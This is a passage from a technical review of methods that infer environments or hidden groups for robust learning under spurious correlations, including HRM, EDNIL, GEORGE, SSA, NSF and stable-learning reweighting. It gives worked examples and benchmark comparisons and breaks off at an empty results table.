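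Theorem 4.3 is the closest thing to a guarantee for the whole method, and it has two parts:

- If the environments already have the correct invariance set, the second step finds the maximal invariant predictor.
- If the maximal invariant predictor is already known and the pool contains data from every environment, some division minimizes the clustering objective and has the correct invariance set.

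Each part assumes that the other half of the problem has been solved. The theorem shows that the correct answer is consistent with both objectives, but not that the loop reaches it from a given start. The second part also allows other divisions that do equally well. For instance, suppose each cluster predicts a probability for the label. Two equal clusters in which colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time then fit the pooled images no better than two clusters at 85%, where colour looks invariant.

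A simplified Colored MNIST, with one column for shape and one for colour, shows how HRM can get stuck on a wrong answer. Suppose there are two clusters, and σ is so small that each must predict its labels almost exactly. If HRM currently treats colour as spurious, clustering separates the images whose colour matches the label from the rest. Shape matches the label in 75% of the images in each cluster, so the second step keeps shape and rejects colour, and the next round does the same. But if HRM currently treats shape as spurious, clustering divides the images by whether their shape matches the label. Colour then matches the label in 85% of the images in each cluster, so the second step keeps colour and rejects shape, and this wrong answer repeats in the same way.

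HRM's answer depends on the first round, which clusters on both columns. When narrow clusters fit every label, the clustering loss depends only on the clusters' sizes and is lower when they are less equal. The part of the loss that varies with size is 0.61 bits per image for a division by colour agreement (85% and 15%), 0.81 bits for shape agreement (75% and 25%) and 1 bit for a division by label (50% and 50%). HRM would therefore choose colour agreement, the same division as EIIL with a colour-only reference model. This would be right on Colored MNIST but wrong on MCOLOR, even though the two datasets have the same pooled data. Further rounds wouldn't help, because the first answer is stable.

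Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that the clustering converges. Each cluster centre is a relation between features and label. A single example has no such relation, so one cannot measure its distance from the centre.

### Extending HRM to images

HRM's mask is of little use for photographs, since the same pixel may show part of a bird in one picture and part of a lake in the next. Features learned by a neural network could replace the columns, but as the network becomes more invariant, it discards the spurious features that the clustering step needs to infer environments.

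Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, avoid this by using features that stay fixed throughout training. Their method, KerHRM, represents an input x by its neural tangent features,

φ(x) = ∇w f_w₀(x),

which measure how much the output of an untrained network f_w₀ would change if each of its parameters changed slightly. For very wide networks, training is approximately a linear regression on these features. A network can have millions of parameters, so KerHRM compresses the features to between 10 and 25 numbers per example.

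In this smaller space, KerHRM looks for a direction θ_inv that predicts the label consistently across the current clusters, using the same kind of gradient-variance penalty as HRM. It trains the actual network with an extra loss that pulls its predictions towards that direction. It then removes the direction from each example's compressed features u,

u − (⟨u, θ_inv⟩ / ‖θ_inv‖²) · θ_inv,

and clusters again on what remains. If the invariant and spurious signals lie at right angles, this leaves the spurious signal intact. In general, though, features at right angles can still be statistically correlated, so the remainder may contain information about the invariant features.

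Liu and colleagues trained KerHRM on 5,000 images from a version of Colored MNIST with 20% label noise instead of the usual 25%. A perfect invariant model would score 80% at test. KerHRM reached 64.8%, compared with 29.6% after its first round, 28.2% for the original HRM and 10.6% for ERM. Over successive rounds, the relationship between colour and label differed more between clusters, and test accuracy rose too.

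IRM scored only 46.8% in this experiment even though it had the environment labels. The training set was small, and Liu and colleagues chose IRM's settings without test data, which Arjovsky and colleagues had used. The comparison therefore doesn't show that inferred environments are generally better than true ones. But it is consistent with a simulation from the same paper, in which IRM lost much more accuracy than KerHRM when the true environments were made more alike. When Liu and colleagues raised the spurious feature's agreement with the label from 70% to 80% in one environment and kept it at 90% in the other, IRM's test accuracy fell from 60.6% to 40.1%, while KerHRM's fell from 72.4% to 69.3%. Using three, four or five clusters instead of two made little difference to KerHRM's accuracy, though Liu and colleagues found that the clustering converges slowly when the number of clusters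 is far from the true number.

### One network with several heads

KerHRM is expensive for large datasets and networks, and later experiments found it unstable. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, proposed a cheaper alternative, EDNIL, which replaces the clusters with output heads on a shared network. Each head e makes its own prediction, and example i belongs to the corresponding environment with probability

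P(e | xᵢ, yᵢ) = exp(−ℓₑ/τ) / Σₖ exp(−ℓₖ/τ),

where ℓₑ is the loss of head e on the example and τ is a constant. If two heads have losses of 0.1 and 0.7 and τ is 0.2, the example belongs to the first head's environment with probability 95%.

EDNIL trains this network to minimize

L_ED + β · I(Y; E) + γ · Varₑ(Rᵉ(Φ)).

The first term pushes the best head for each example to fit it better and the other heads to fit it worse. The second penalizes any dependence between the inferred environment and the label, which prevents the heads from dividing the data by label. The third penalizes differences between environments in the average loss Rᵉ of the current invariant model Φ, so that the heads don't divide the data by something Φ already relies on. A separate network learns the invariant model by IRM on the inferred environments, and training alternates between the two networks.

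Huang and colleagues tested the last two terms on a version of Adult-Confounded where 90% of men and 10% of women have high incomes in training, with the figures reversed at test. EDNIL reached 77.5% test accuracy. Without the label term, it divided the data by label and reached 41.3%, about the same as ERM's 40.7%. Without the feedback from the invariant model, it reached 72.5%, and its results varied more between runs. The label term assumes that the environment and the label are independent. This assumption would fail if, for example, one hospital in a dataset treated sicker patients than the others.

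The table gives test accuracy in percent for the reversed Adult-Confounded data, Colored MNIST with 20% label noise, and the worst Waterbirds group. Huang and colleagues built ideal environments for IRM from the known spurious features, so IRM serves as an oracle.

| Method | Adult-Confounded | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 40.7 | 21.7 | 72.8 |
| EIIL | 70.2 | 63.1 | 68.6 |
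| KerHRM | 67.9 | 58.0 | not run |
| EDNIL | 77.5 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| IRM with ideal environments | 78.8 | 75.2 | 83.2 |

KerHRM's standard deviation across ten runs on Colored MNIST was 11.5 points. Its five best runs averaged 66.1%, but identifying them requires shifted test data. The Waterbirds scores aren't comparable with those in other papers, because Huang and colleagues merged the original training set with the balanced validation set before setting aside 10% for validation. The merge weakened the spurious correlation and probably explains ERM's unusually high score.

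The gains were smaller on SNLI, a language dataset where the task is to judge how a second sentence relates to a first. The wording of the second sentence often gives away the answer. On examples where this cue misleads, ERM scored 52.6%, EDNIL 54.5% and the oracle 56.9%.

EDNIL is less sensitive than EIIL to when the initial ERM training stops. Huang and colleagues chose its settings to maximize accuracy in the worst of its inferred environments, measured on held-out training data. They therefore did not need the group-labelled validation data that LfF and JTT require.

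The theorem of Lin and colleagues still applies to EDNIL. EDNIL relies on shape in Colored MNIST, so it would fail on the same pooled data if colour were the invariant feature and shape the spurious one, as in MCOLOR. Huang and colleagues varied the strength of the colour correlation, but shape was always the invariant feature.

### Alternating assignment for dynamical systems

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System*, use a similar alternation to predict how physical and biological systems change over time. One example is a population of predators and prey whose interaction rates differ between environments. The data are trajectories without environment labels, each recording how one system evolved. The model has parameters θ shared by all environments and parameters φₑ specific to each environment e.

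The method, DynaInfer, assigns each trajectory to the environment whose current model predicts it with the smallest error. It then retrains all the parameters on the new assignments and repeats. This resembles k-means clustering, with models in place of cluster centres. Liu and colleagues prove that the training loss never rises from one round to the next if each retraining finds the best parameters for the current assignments. HRM has no such result, because its two steps minimize different objectives. Even with this guarantee, DynaInfer can still stop at a poor solution, as k-means can.

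The predator–prey experiment had nine environments with four trajectories each. With one of the base models, treating all the data as a single environment gave a mean squared test error of 0.074. DynaInfer reduced this to 0.000079, close to the 0.000070 achieved with the true environment labels. With another base model, DynaInfer's error was almost six times the error achieved with the true labels.

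The assumed number of environments affected the error most when it was too low. The error was 0.0070 with five environments and 0.0012 with eight. Above nine, it stayed mostly between 0.0001 and 0.0004, and DynaInfer left many of the extra environments unused. The paper also describes an experiment on robot movements, but the results table for that experiment repeats the predator–prey figures exactly, so it can't count as further evidence.

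Trajectories contain far more information about their environments than single images do. In the predator–prey data, the right model's error on the first trajectory was more than 10,000 times smaller than that of any other model. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, an image whose colour matches its label has only a 53% chance of coming from the environment with the stronger correlation.

DynaInfer also has an easier goal. It keeps what is specific to each environment instead of discarding it, so it doesn't need to identify which features are spurious. But it has to identify the environment again at test time, from the first few moments of each new trajectory. To adapt to new environments, it needs labelled trajectories from them.

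## Can hidden groups be recovered by clustering or from a few annotations?

Clustering can recover hidden groups if a network's internal representation separates them, and a few annotations can do so if someone already knows which attribute to annotate. Both approaches try to reconstruct the missing group labels and then use them in group DRO or a similar method. Unlike HRM, most of these methods fix the groups before training the final model.

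### GEORGE: clusters as groups

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, study hidden stratification, where a class contains several distinct kinds of example and a model does badly on one of them without anyone noticing. Their method, GEORGE, first trains an ordinary classifier and takes the activations of its last hidden layer as features. It reduces the number of dimensions with UMAP, then clusters each class separately. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds would ideally split into those on water and those on land. GEORGE then trains a new model with group DRO, using the clusters as groups, and keeps the version with the best accuracy on its worst validation cluster, so it uses no group labels in training or validation.

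Common clustering algorithms such as k-means often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. This is a serious problem because the model tends to fail on the small clusters. GEORGE therefore chooses the number of clusters using a score of how well separated they are, splits them further to look for small ones, and filters out splits that seem to be artefacts.

### When clusters match groups

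Sohoni and colleagues give a reason to expect that the important groups can be found. A classifier's prediction depends only on its features, so if two groups within a class had the same distribution of features, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore implies that the groups are at least partly separable, and a larger gap implies more separation.

But partial separation doesn't guarantee a clean cluster. As with a model's errors, stray examples from a large group can outnumber a small one.

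The paper's main theorem assumes that each group's features follow their own normal distribution. Under some technical conditions, the worst-group loss then approaches the best achievable value at a rate of about 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, which is also the rate with true group labels. The proof doesn't assign examples to groups, since this can't be done reliably when the distributions overlap. It weights the loss on an example x by

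w(x, c) = p(x | group c) / p(x | class),

which gives an unbiased estimate of the average loss in group c. For instance, if x has a 50% chance of belonging to a group that makes up 5% of its class, its weight is 10. GEORGE itself uses hard cluster assignments in the experiments, and nothing ensures that a trained network's features are normally distributed.

Even clean clusters may reflect something irrelevant. In a digit-recognition task, 60% of GEORGE's runs split the 7s by handwriting style. Lin and colleagues' theorem also applies to clustering. Colored MNIST and MCOLOR have the same pooled data, so the same procedure should find the same clusters in both.

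### GEORGE's results and failures

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for every dataset except ISIC, a set of skin-lesion photographs. For ISIC it gives AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. About half of the benign ISIC images contain a coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify, so the hard group is the benign images without one. The U-MNIST task is to separate digits below 5 from the rest, using data from which Sohoni and colleagues removed 95% of the 8s. The group DRO figure for Waterbirds comes from *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*.

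| Dataset | ERM | GEORGE | Group DRO with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3 | 76.2 | 90.7 |
| U-MNIST | 93.9 | 95.7 | 96.8 |
| CelebA | 40.3 | 53.7 | 89.3 |
| ISIC, images without patches | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 22 points comes from Waterbirds, where GEORGE reached 83.3% and ERM 60.7% when the balanced validation set was used to decide when to stop training both. With the validation data used in the table, which is reweighted to match the training proportions, the gain falls to 13 points. A balanced validation set helps even without group labels for the images.

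On CelebA, GEORGE's best cluster contained about 88% of the blond men, but men made up only 14% of it. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered features from BiT, a network pretrained on a very large image collection, men made up 93% of the best cluster, and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. On the other datasets, BiT features did worse than the ordinary classifier's features. The researchers left choosing between representations automatically for future work, so a user without group labels would have to guess which to use.

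GEORGE may be more reliable for detecting poor performance on hidden groups than for fixing it. On Waterbirds, the ordinary model's accuracy was 97.3% overall, 76.8% on the worst cluster and 63.3% on the worst true group, so the clusters revealed the problem but understated it. On ISIC, 70% of runs found a cluster in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in the other clusters, even though the model was trained without biopsy information. The model's AUROC was 0.957 overall but 0.875 on the biopsied group, which matters to a clinic that sets one decision threshold for all patients.

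### Spreading a few annotations over the dataset

With partial annotation, only a small set of examples has group labels. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022) note in *Spread Spurious Attribute* that methods such as JTT use this set only to tune hyperparameters. Their method, SSA, uses it to train a network that predicts the spurious attribute, such as the background in Waterbirds.

The attribute predictor learns from two sources. On annotated examples it minimizes ordinary cross-entropy. On the others it takes its own most likely answer as a pseudo-label, and learns from it only if the confidence exceeds a threshold τ:

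loss = CE(p̂, a) on annotated examples + 1[max p̂ ≥ τ] · CE(p̂, â) on the rest,

where p̂ is the predicted distribution over attributes, a is the true attribute and â is the pseudo-label. A single threshold would let the majority groups dominate, because the predictor becomes confident about them sooner. SSA therefore fixes the threshold for the rarest group and raises the others until each group contributes about the same number of examples. In one CelebA experiment, this increased the share of blond men among the pseudo-labelled examples used for training from 0.68% to 29.5%.

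SSA holds out part of the unannotated data while it trains the predictor, uses the predictor to label that part, and repeats this until every training example has a pseudo-label. The thresholds no longer apply at this stage, so even low-confidence examples receive a label. Group DRO then trains the final model on these labels and uses the annotated set for validation.

The annotations also identify the feature that the predictor should not rely on, which is colour in Colored MNIST and shape in MCOLOR. The pooled data lack this information. With it, SSA can treat the two datasets differently.

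The next table shows how worst-group accuracy changed as Nam and colleagues reduced the annotated share of the validation set. JTT used the same annotations only for tuning.

| Share annotated | Waterbirds: SSA | Waterbirds: JTT | CelebA: SSA | CelebA: JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.0 | 86.7 | 89.8 | 81.1 |
| 20% | 88.9 | 84.0 | 88.9 | 81.1 |
| 10% | 88.9 | 86.9 | 90.0 | 81.1 |
| 5% | 87.1 | 76.0 | 86.7 | 82.2 |

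Group DRO with labels for the whole training set reached 89.2% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA. SSA did almost as well until the share of annotated images fell to 5%, or about 60 images for Waterbirds and 993 for CelebA. On MultiNLI, SSA reached 76.5% with 4,123 annotations, compared with 76.6% for group DRO.

The Waterbirds results understate how many annotations SSA would usually need, though, because the validation set is balanced. At the 10% level, SSA trained its attribute predictor on 58 annotated validation images, 6 of them from the rarest group, waterbirds on land. A random sample of 58 training images would usually contain at most one. CelebA is a more realistic test, since its groups have similar proportions in the training and validation sets. There, only 8 of the 993 annotated images showed blond men.

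### How pseudo-label errors dilute a small group

Even an accurate attribute predictor can produce a badly contaminated minority group. CelebA's training set has 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men. With 10% of the CelebA annotations, SSA's predictor correctly identified 83.6% of the blond men and 95.1% of the blond women. Applied to the training set, these rates give

- 0.836 × 1,387 ≈ 1,160 men labelled as men, and
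- 0.049 × 22,880 ≈ 1,121 women labelled as men.

Only about half of the pseudo-labelled "blond men" are therefore men.

The same arithmetic applies to GEORGE's clusters. The last column below gives the accuracy a model would have on each reconstructed group if it classified every blond woman correctly and every blond man incorrectly. Its true worst-group accuracy would be zero.

| Source of the "blond men" group | Men | Women | Share of men | Apparent accuracy |
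|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 1,387 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| GEORGE, BiT features | 943 | 71 | 93% | 7% |
| SSA, 10% annotated | 1,160 | 1,121 | 51% | 49% |
| SSA, 5% annotated | 1,050 | 1,670 | 39% | 61% |
| GEORGE, ordinary features | 1,221 | 7,498 | 14% | 86% |

At 49% apparent accuracy, the contaminated group would still clearly be the worst, which may explain why SSA did as well with half-correct labels as group DRO did with true ones. At 86%, group DRO has a much weaker signal to use, and GEORGE's result with ordinary features was by far the worst of the five. The comparison is rough because SSA also had true labels for validation.

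SSA's separate thresholds find more of the blond men but also mislabel more of the blond women as men, a trade-off that Nam and colleagues' recall figures don't show directly. With a single threshold, the predictor found 76.4% of the blond men and mislabelled only 1.2% of the blond women, so men would have made up 79% of the pseudo-group instead of 51%. But failing to find men is also a problem, because they join the much larger group of women, where they have almost no effect on the average loss.

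### Spending the same labels on the last layer

A simpler option is to keep an ordinary network and retrain only its last layer on the annotated examples. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* calls this deep feature reweighting (DFR). DFR fits a logistic regression to the network's features, using equal numbers of examples from each group.

DFR works only if the network has already learned the invariant feature. The same is true of AFR, which uses error-based weights in place of group labels. Networks trained on Waterbirds do seem to learn this feature. A network trained on the standard dataset scored 73.8% on the worst group, but 93.7% when the test images showed the birds on a plain grey background. Even a network that saw no minority examples in training scored 94% on grey backgrounds, compared with 38.4% on the original images. These networks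 started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which probably helped them represent birds.

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists worst-group accuracies for DFR that can be compared with SSA's. Both methods used annotations for the validation set.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| SSA | 89.0 | 89.8 | 76.6 | 69.9 |

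Neither DFR nor SSA is consistently better. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* reports slightly lower figures for DFR, 92.1% on Waterbirds and 86.9% on CelebA. DFR needs much less compute, because SSA has to train an attribute predictor several times and then a new classifier.

SSA becomes the better choice when annotations are scarce and the minority is rare. With 8 blond men among 993 annotated photographs, a balanced set can contain only 8 images from each of the four groups, so DFR would leave 961 annotations unused. SSA can learn what men and women look like from all 993, including the people with dark hair. DFR also can't recover information that the network discards before the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) points out that useful attributes are sometimes lost this way. It reports significant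 gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks after retraining a classifier on selected features from all layers.

### Grouping by the nearest class centre

Li and colleagues group examples without annotations or a general clustering algorithm. Their method, NSF, computes the average feature vector of each class and finds which average is closest to each example. A waterbird whose features are closer to the average landbird than to the average waterbird is presumably pictured on land.

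Their theory uses a simple model with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. The invariant feature equals y. The spurious feature equals B·a, where a matches y with probability ρ and B is the feature's strength. The class averages are then (2ρ − 1)B·y for the spurious feature and y for the invariant one. Comparing distances shows that an example with a ≠ y lies closer to the wrong class exactly when

(2ρ − 1)B² > 1.

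The method finds a minority only if the spurious feature is at least 1.05 times as strong as the invariant one when ρ = 0.95, or 2.24 times as strong when ρ = 0.6. Below that threshold, every example lies closest to its own class.

NSF then averages the two subgroups of each class with equal weight. With ρ = 0.95 and B = 2, the ordinary average of the spurious feature in class 1 is 1.8, but the balanced average is zero. The invariant feature's average stays at 1. NSF rescales each feature to bring examples close to their balanced class average, which shrinks the spurious feature. It then retrains the classifier on equal numbers of examples from the two subgroups.

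NSF reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.1% on Waterbirds (compared with 91.4% for group DRO), 84.3% on CelebA (88.9%) and 73.1% on MultiNLI (77.7%). When Li and colleagues replaced the subgroups with random ones, accuracy on Waterbirds was 74.0%. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, NSF raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2%, but average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.9%. On CivilComments, NSF reached 79.5%, almost ten points above group DRO with true group labels. This margin is surprising and needs independent confirmation.

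NSF learns its rescaling from validation data without group labels, and it benefits on Waterbirds because the validation set is balanced. The theorem wouldn't apply to class averages computed on that set, because ρ is 0.5 there.

Li and colleagues say their assumption does not depend on the task. They support this by swapping the roles in CelebA, so that the model predicts gender and hair colour is spurious. Worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 92.4%. But swapping the label changes the pooled data, so this is an easier test than MCOLOR. The theory also assumes that the invariant feature always matches the label. If labels were noisy and colour were a strong feature, the examples closest to the wrong class in both Colored MNIST and MCOLOR would be those with the "wrong" colour, and NSF would suppress colour in both.

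### A tree of easy and hard examples

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) builds the groups into the classifier. Its method, neural classification trees (NCT), starts with one branch per class and trains briefly. It then sends the examples it classifies correctly to an easy sub-branch and the others to a hard one. NCT trains a separate output head for each sub-branch and can split the sub-branches again. At test time, the head with the highest score determines both the class and the inferred group.

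On Waterbirds, NCT's hard landbird branch captured 82% of the landbirds on water, and worst-group accuracy was 88.0%. On CelebA, the hard blond branch captured 73% of the blond men, and worst-group accuracy was 86.1%. The easy blond branch kept only 74% of the blond women. If the rest went to the hard branch, they would outnumber the men there by almost six to one at the training proportions, so dilution doesn't always ruin a method. When training on CelebA, NCT samples equally from each branch, which gives the hard branch extra weight whatever its average loss.

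NCT didn't help on U-MNIST, where it scored 93.7% and ERM scored 93.9%. The first model already classifies many of the rare 8s correctly, so its errors can't be used to find them. GEORGE scored 95.7%, which suggests that clustering has an advantage when a hidden group looks distinctive but isn't especially hard to classify.

NCT uses the worst accuracy among its inferred groups to choose the depth of the tree. During training, the rank correlation between this measure and true worst-group accuracy was 0.92 on CelebA and 0.87 on Waterbirds, but only 0.43 on U-MNIST.

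### Clustering explanations

Another approach clusters explanations of a model's decisions. For an image classifier, an explanation is usually a heatmap of the pixels that contributed to the prediction. If some heatmaps highlight the bird and others the water, the images may fall into two groups. According to *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, ExMap, one such method, reached 92.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA.

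Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested the idea under harsher conditions, with small datasets and an extremely strong spurious correlation that was also present in the validation data. They ran each method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy).

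SpRAy makes a heatmap for each image by passing the model's output score back through the network. The score is split among neurons in proportion to their contributions until it reaches the pixels. SpRAy then links similar heatmaps in a graph and clusters the graph. A person inspects the clusters to decide which show a shortcut. In a simple case where half of the images of the digit 0 were red and the rest white, the heatmaps formed two clear clusters, one for colour and one for shape.

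Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex or the groups severely imbalanced, the conditions in which reconstructed labels would be most useful. Pixel heatmaps also can't easily separate features that occupy the same place, such as an object's shape and a colour cast over the whole image, though explanations taken from deeper layers can help. Even with correct labels, the validation set contained too few minority examples for reliable tuning.

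The most consistent method in the study, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), doesn't need group labels. It alters an image until the model changes its prediction, then asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. Suppose a model detects smiles partly from a watermark, and a bolder watermark makes it classify an unsmiling face as smiling. The teacher answers that the person still isn't smiling, and CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. This creates minority examples even if the dataset had none. The teacher can be a human expert or, for large experiments, an unbiased model, but either must already be able to tell the intended feature from the shortcut.

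## Can reweighting samples to decorrelate features replace environments?

Reweighting can replace environment labels only when the target depends on the inputs in the same way in every environment and the model goes wrong because it is too simple to express that dependence. Stable learning, the line of research built on this idea, weights the training examples so that the input features become statistically independent. It never divides the data into environments or groups, and it chooses weights based mainly on how the inputs relate to one another, whereas JTT and similar methods use a model's errors.

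The motivation for decorrelating features comes from misspecified models, which can't match the true relation whatever their parameters. Such a model can reduce its error by using one feature to stand in for the part of another feature's effect that it can't express. This stops working when the correlation between the two features changes.

### A worked example

Suppose a drug cures patients at doses of 2 or 3 units and does nothing at 0 or 1, and all four doses are equally common. Half of the patients attend a specialist clinic, which has no effect on recovery. The binary features "high dose" (2 or 3 units) and "specialist clinic" agree for 80% of patients.

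A linear regression of recovery on dose and clinic can't represent the jump between 1 and 2 units. It gives dose a coefficient of 0.36 per unit and clinic a coefficient of 0.17, because attending the clinic is a clue that the dose was above the threshold.

If the two binary features were independent, each of their four combinations would make up 25% of the data. In fact the two agreeing combinations make up 40% each and the two disagreeing ones 10% each. The weights that restore independence are therefore

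0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625 for agreeing pairs and 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5 for disagreeing pairs.

With these weights, the regression gives dose a coefficient of 0.40 and the clinic zero. On data like the training data, its mean squared error is 0.050, slightly worse than the 0.045 without weights. But if high dose and clinic agree for only 20% of patients at test time, the unweighted regression's error rises to 0.073, while the weighted regression's error stays at 0.050. A regression that had "high dose" as an input would be correctly specified and would ignore the clinic without any weights.

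The weights also make the estimates noisier, because a few examples count for much more than the others. The effective sample size, n / E[w²], is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. Here E[w²] = 0.8 × 0.625² + 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.5625, so the effective sample size is 64% of n.

### From causal inference to decorrelated regression

Stable learning grew out of methods for estimating causal effects. A researcher who compares treated and untreated patients can weight them so that age, income and other characteristics have the same distribution in both groups. *A Survey of Out-of-distribution Generalization for Graph Machine Learning* (2024) describes stable learning as an extension of this approach that uses each input feature in turn as the treatment.

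Shen, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Causally Regularized Learning with Agnostic Data Selection Bias*, applied the idea to classification with binary features. Standard balancing would need a separate set of weights for each feature. Their method, causally regularized logistic regression (CRLR), learns one set for all of them. Leaving out the penalties on the size of the weights and coefficients, it aims to

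minimize over W and β: Σᵢ Wᵢ · log(1 + exp((1 − 2yᵢ) xᵢβ)) + λ · Σⱼ ‖m₁(j) − m₀(j)‖².

The first term is the weighted logistic loss. In the second term, m₁(j) is the weighted average of the other features among examples that have feature j, and m₀(j) is the same average among examples that lack it. In the drug example, 80% of high-dose patients and 20% of low-dose patients attend the clinic. Weighting the majority in each dose group by 0.625 and the minority by 2.5 makes both attendance rates 50%.

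Shen and colleagues tested CRLR on photographs of ten categories, each in five contexts, such as dogs on grass, on a beach or in snow. They trained on three contexts and tested on a fifth that appeared in neither training nor validation. Two thirds of the training images came from one context. CRLR had the highest accuracy in nine of the ten categories. For dogs it reached 72.7%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary logistic regression and 58.6% for the best alternative. The datasets were small, and the image features were hand-designed.

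On a second image benchmark, CRLR averaged 89.5% and logistic regression 81.0%. But logistic regression averaged 88.8% with a standard sparsity penalty, which CRLR also includes, so balancing the features accounts for little of CRLR's gain on this benchmark.

Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, extended the approach to continuous features and made misspecification the central problem. They assume that the features divide into stable ones, S, and unstable ones, V, with

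E[Y | S, V] = E[Y | S] = f(S)

in every environment. The analyst fits a linear model, but f also contains a nonlinear part. If V correlates with that part in the training data, ordinary least squares (OLS) gives V a nonzero coefficient, as it did with the clinic. Their method, decorrelated weighting regression (DWR), aims to

minimize over W and β: Σᵢ Wᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢβ)², subject to Σⱼ ‖Cov_W(Xⱼ, X₋ⱼ)‖² < λ₂,

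where Cov_W is the covariance in the weighted data and X₋ⱼ is all the features except Xⱼ. Further constraints keep the coefficients small and the weights nonnegative and not too variable. The objective has an odd side effect. Because it also minimizes the weighted loss over the weights, it favours examples that the model already fits, the opposite of what JTT does. Only the constraints hold this tendency back.

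In a simulation with ten features and 2,000 examples, DWR reduced the total error in the coefficients of V from 0.332 to 0.077. Average test error fell from 0.514 to 0.473, and its standard deviation across test environments fell from 0.090 to 0.012. DWR did worse than OLS in test environments where V's correlation with the label was similar to that in training, because V still helped predict the label there.

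Kuang and colleagues found the same pattern when they predicted air pollution from the weather in ten US states. DWR, trained on one state, did worse than the baselines in similar states and better in very different ones. But they chose the settings using data from four states, so the experiment used some information about environments.

### Weights from a classifier

In its basic form, DWR removes only linear correlation, but features can also depend on each other in nonlinear ways. For example, a feature that marks both very low and very high temperatures may have no linear correlation with temperature. Kuang and colleagues suggest adding powers of the features to account for such cases.

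Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, aim for full independence instead. Their sample reweighted decorrelation operator (SRDO) uses the density ratio

w(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂) · … · P(x_p) / P(x₁, x₂, …, x_p),

which is the formula behind the weights in the drug example. Estimating these densities directly is hard with many features, so SRDO takes a shortcut. It shuffles each column of the dataset separately, which breaks every link between columns, and trains a classifier to tell shuffled rows from real ones. The weight of a real row is the classifier's odds that the row is shuffled. A perfect classifier would give an agreeing pair in the drug example a 38% chance of being shuffled, and 0.385 / 0.615 is 0.625 again.

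Their analysis shows why correlated inputs are dangerous. Suppose the true relation is linear apart from an error b(x) that never exceeds δ in size. Even with unlimited data, OLS can miss the linear coefficients by up to δ/γ, where γ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. For two standardized features with correlation 0.6, this bound is 1.6δ. At a correlation of 0.98 it is 7.1δ. Decorrelating the features brings γ close to 1, but the weights add noise. The total error is of the order of

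δ/γ̃ + σ √(E[w²] / n) / γ̃,

where σ is the standard deviation of the label noise and γ̃ is the value of γ after weighting. The first term doesn't depend on the number of examples n, so more data can't remove it. The second shrinks as n grows, so reweighting pays off mainly in large datasets.

The simulations fit this account. The table shows results for training data in which pairs of features had a correlation of 0.9. It gives the total error in the coefficients and the average test error, with the standard deviation of the test error across environments in brackets.

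| Training examples | Coefficient error: OLS | Coefficient error: SRDO | Test error: OLS | Test error: SRDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.241 | 3.421 | 1.382 (0.153) | 1.385 (0.126) |
| 2,000 | 3.184 | 2.810 | 1.613 (0.263) | 1.384 (0.150) |
| 10,000 | 3.168 | 2.762 | 1.574 (0.243) | 1.269 (0.093) |

The simulation results do not seem to match the paper's formula for b(x). That formula is linear in the features, which would make the linear model correct, and then no weighting could change the coefficients much with 10,000 examples. The experiments presumably used a different term.

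Shen and colleagues also used real data, training on the sale prices of houses built between 1900 and 1919 and testing on houses built in six periods. SRDO did about as well as the alternatives on the first two periods and better on the last four.

### StableNet

These methods need a fixed table of features, but a neural network's features change as it learns. *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) adapted the approach to images with StableNet. StableNet alternates between training a network on weighted examples and updating the weights to make the network's current features Z independent of one another.

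Two variables are independent if no function of one correlates with any function of the other. Checking every function is impossible, so StableNet samples a few of the form

h(z) = √2 · cos(ωz + φ),

with ω drawn from a standard normal distribution and φ drawn uniformly between 0 and 2π. These are called random Fourier features. The weights then

minimize over w: Σ_{i<j} ‖Ĉ_w(Zᵢ, Zⱼ)‖²,

where Ĉ_w(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) is the matrix of weighted covariances between the sampled functions of Zᵢ and those of Zⱼ. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which five functions per variable were enough. Because a network sees only a small batch of images at a time, StableNet also keeps running averages of features and weights from earlier batches, and uses them when it computes the new weights.

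The table gives test accuracy in percent. DG-MMLD infers environments by clustering, and RSC is a regularization method that also needs no environment labels. "Unbalanced" means one training environment has five times as many images as each of the others. VLCS combines four photograph collections, NICO shows objects in varied contexts, and MNIST-M puts digits on photographic backgrounds.

| Benchmark | Ordinary network | DG-MMLD | RSC | StableNet |
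|---|---|---|---|---|
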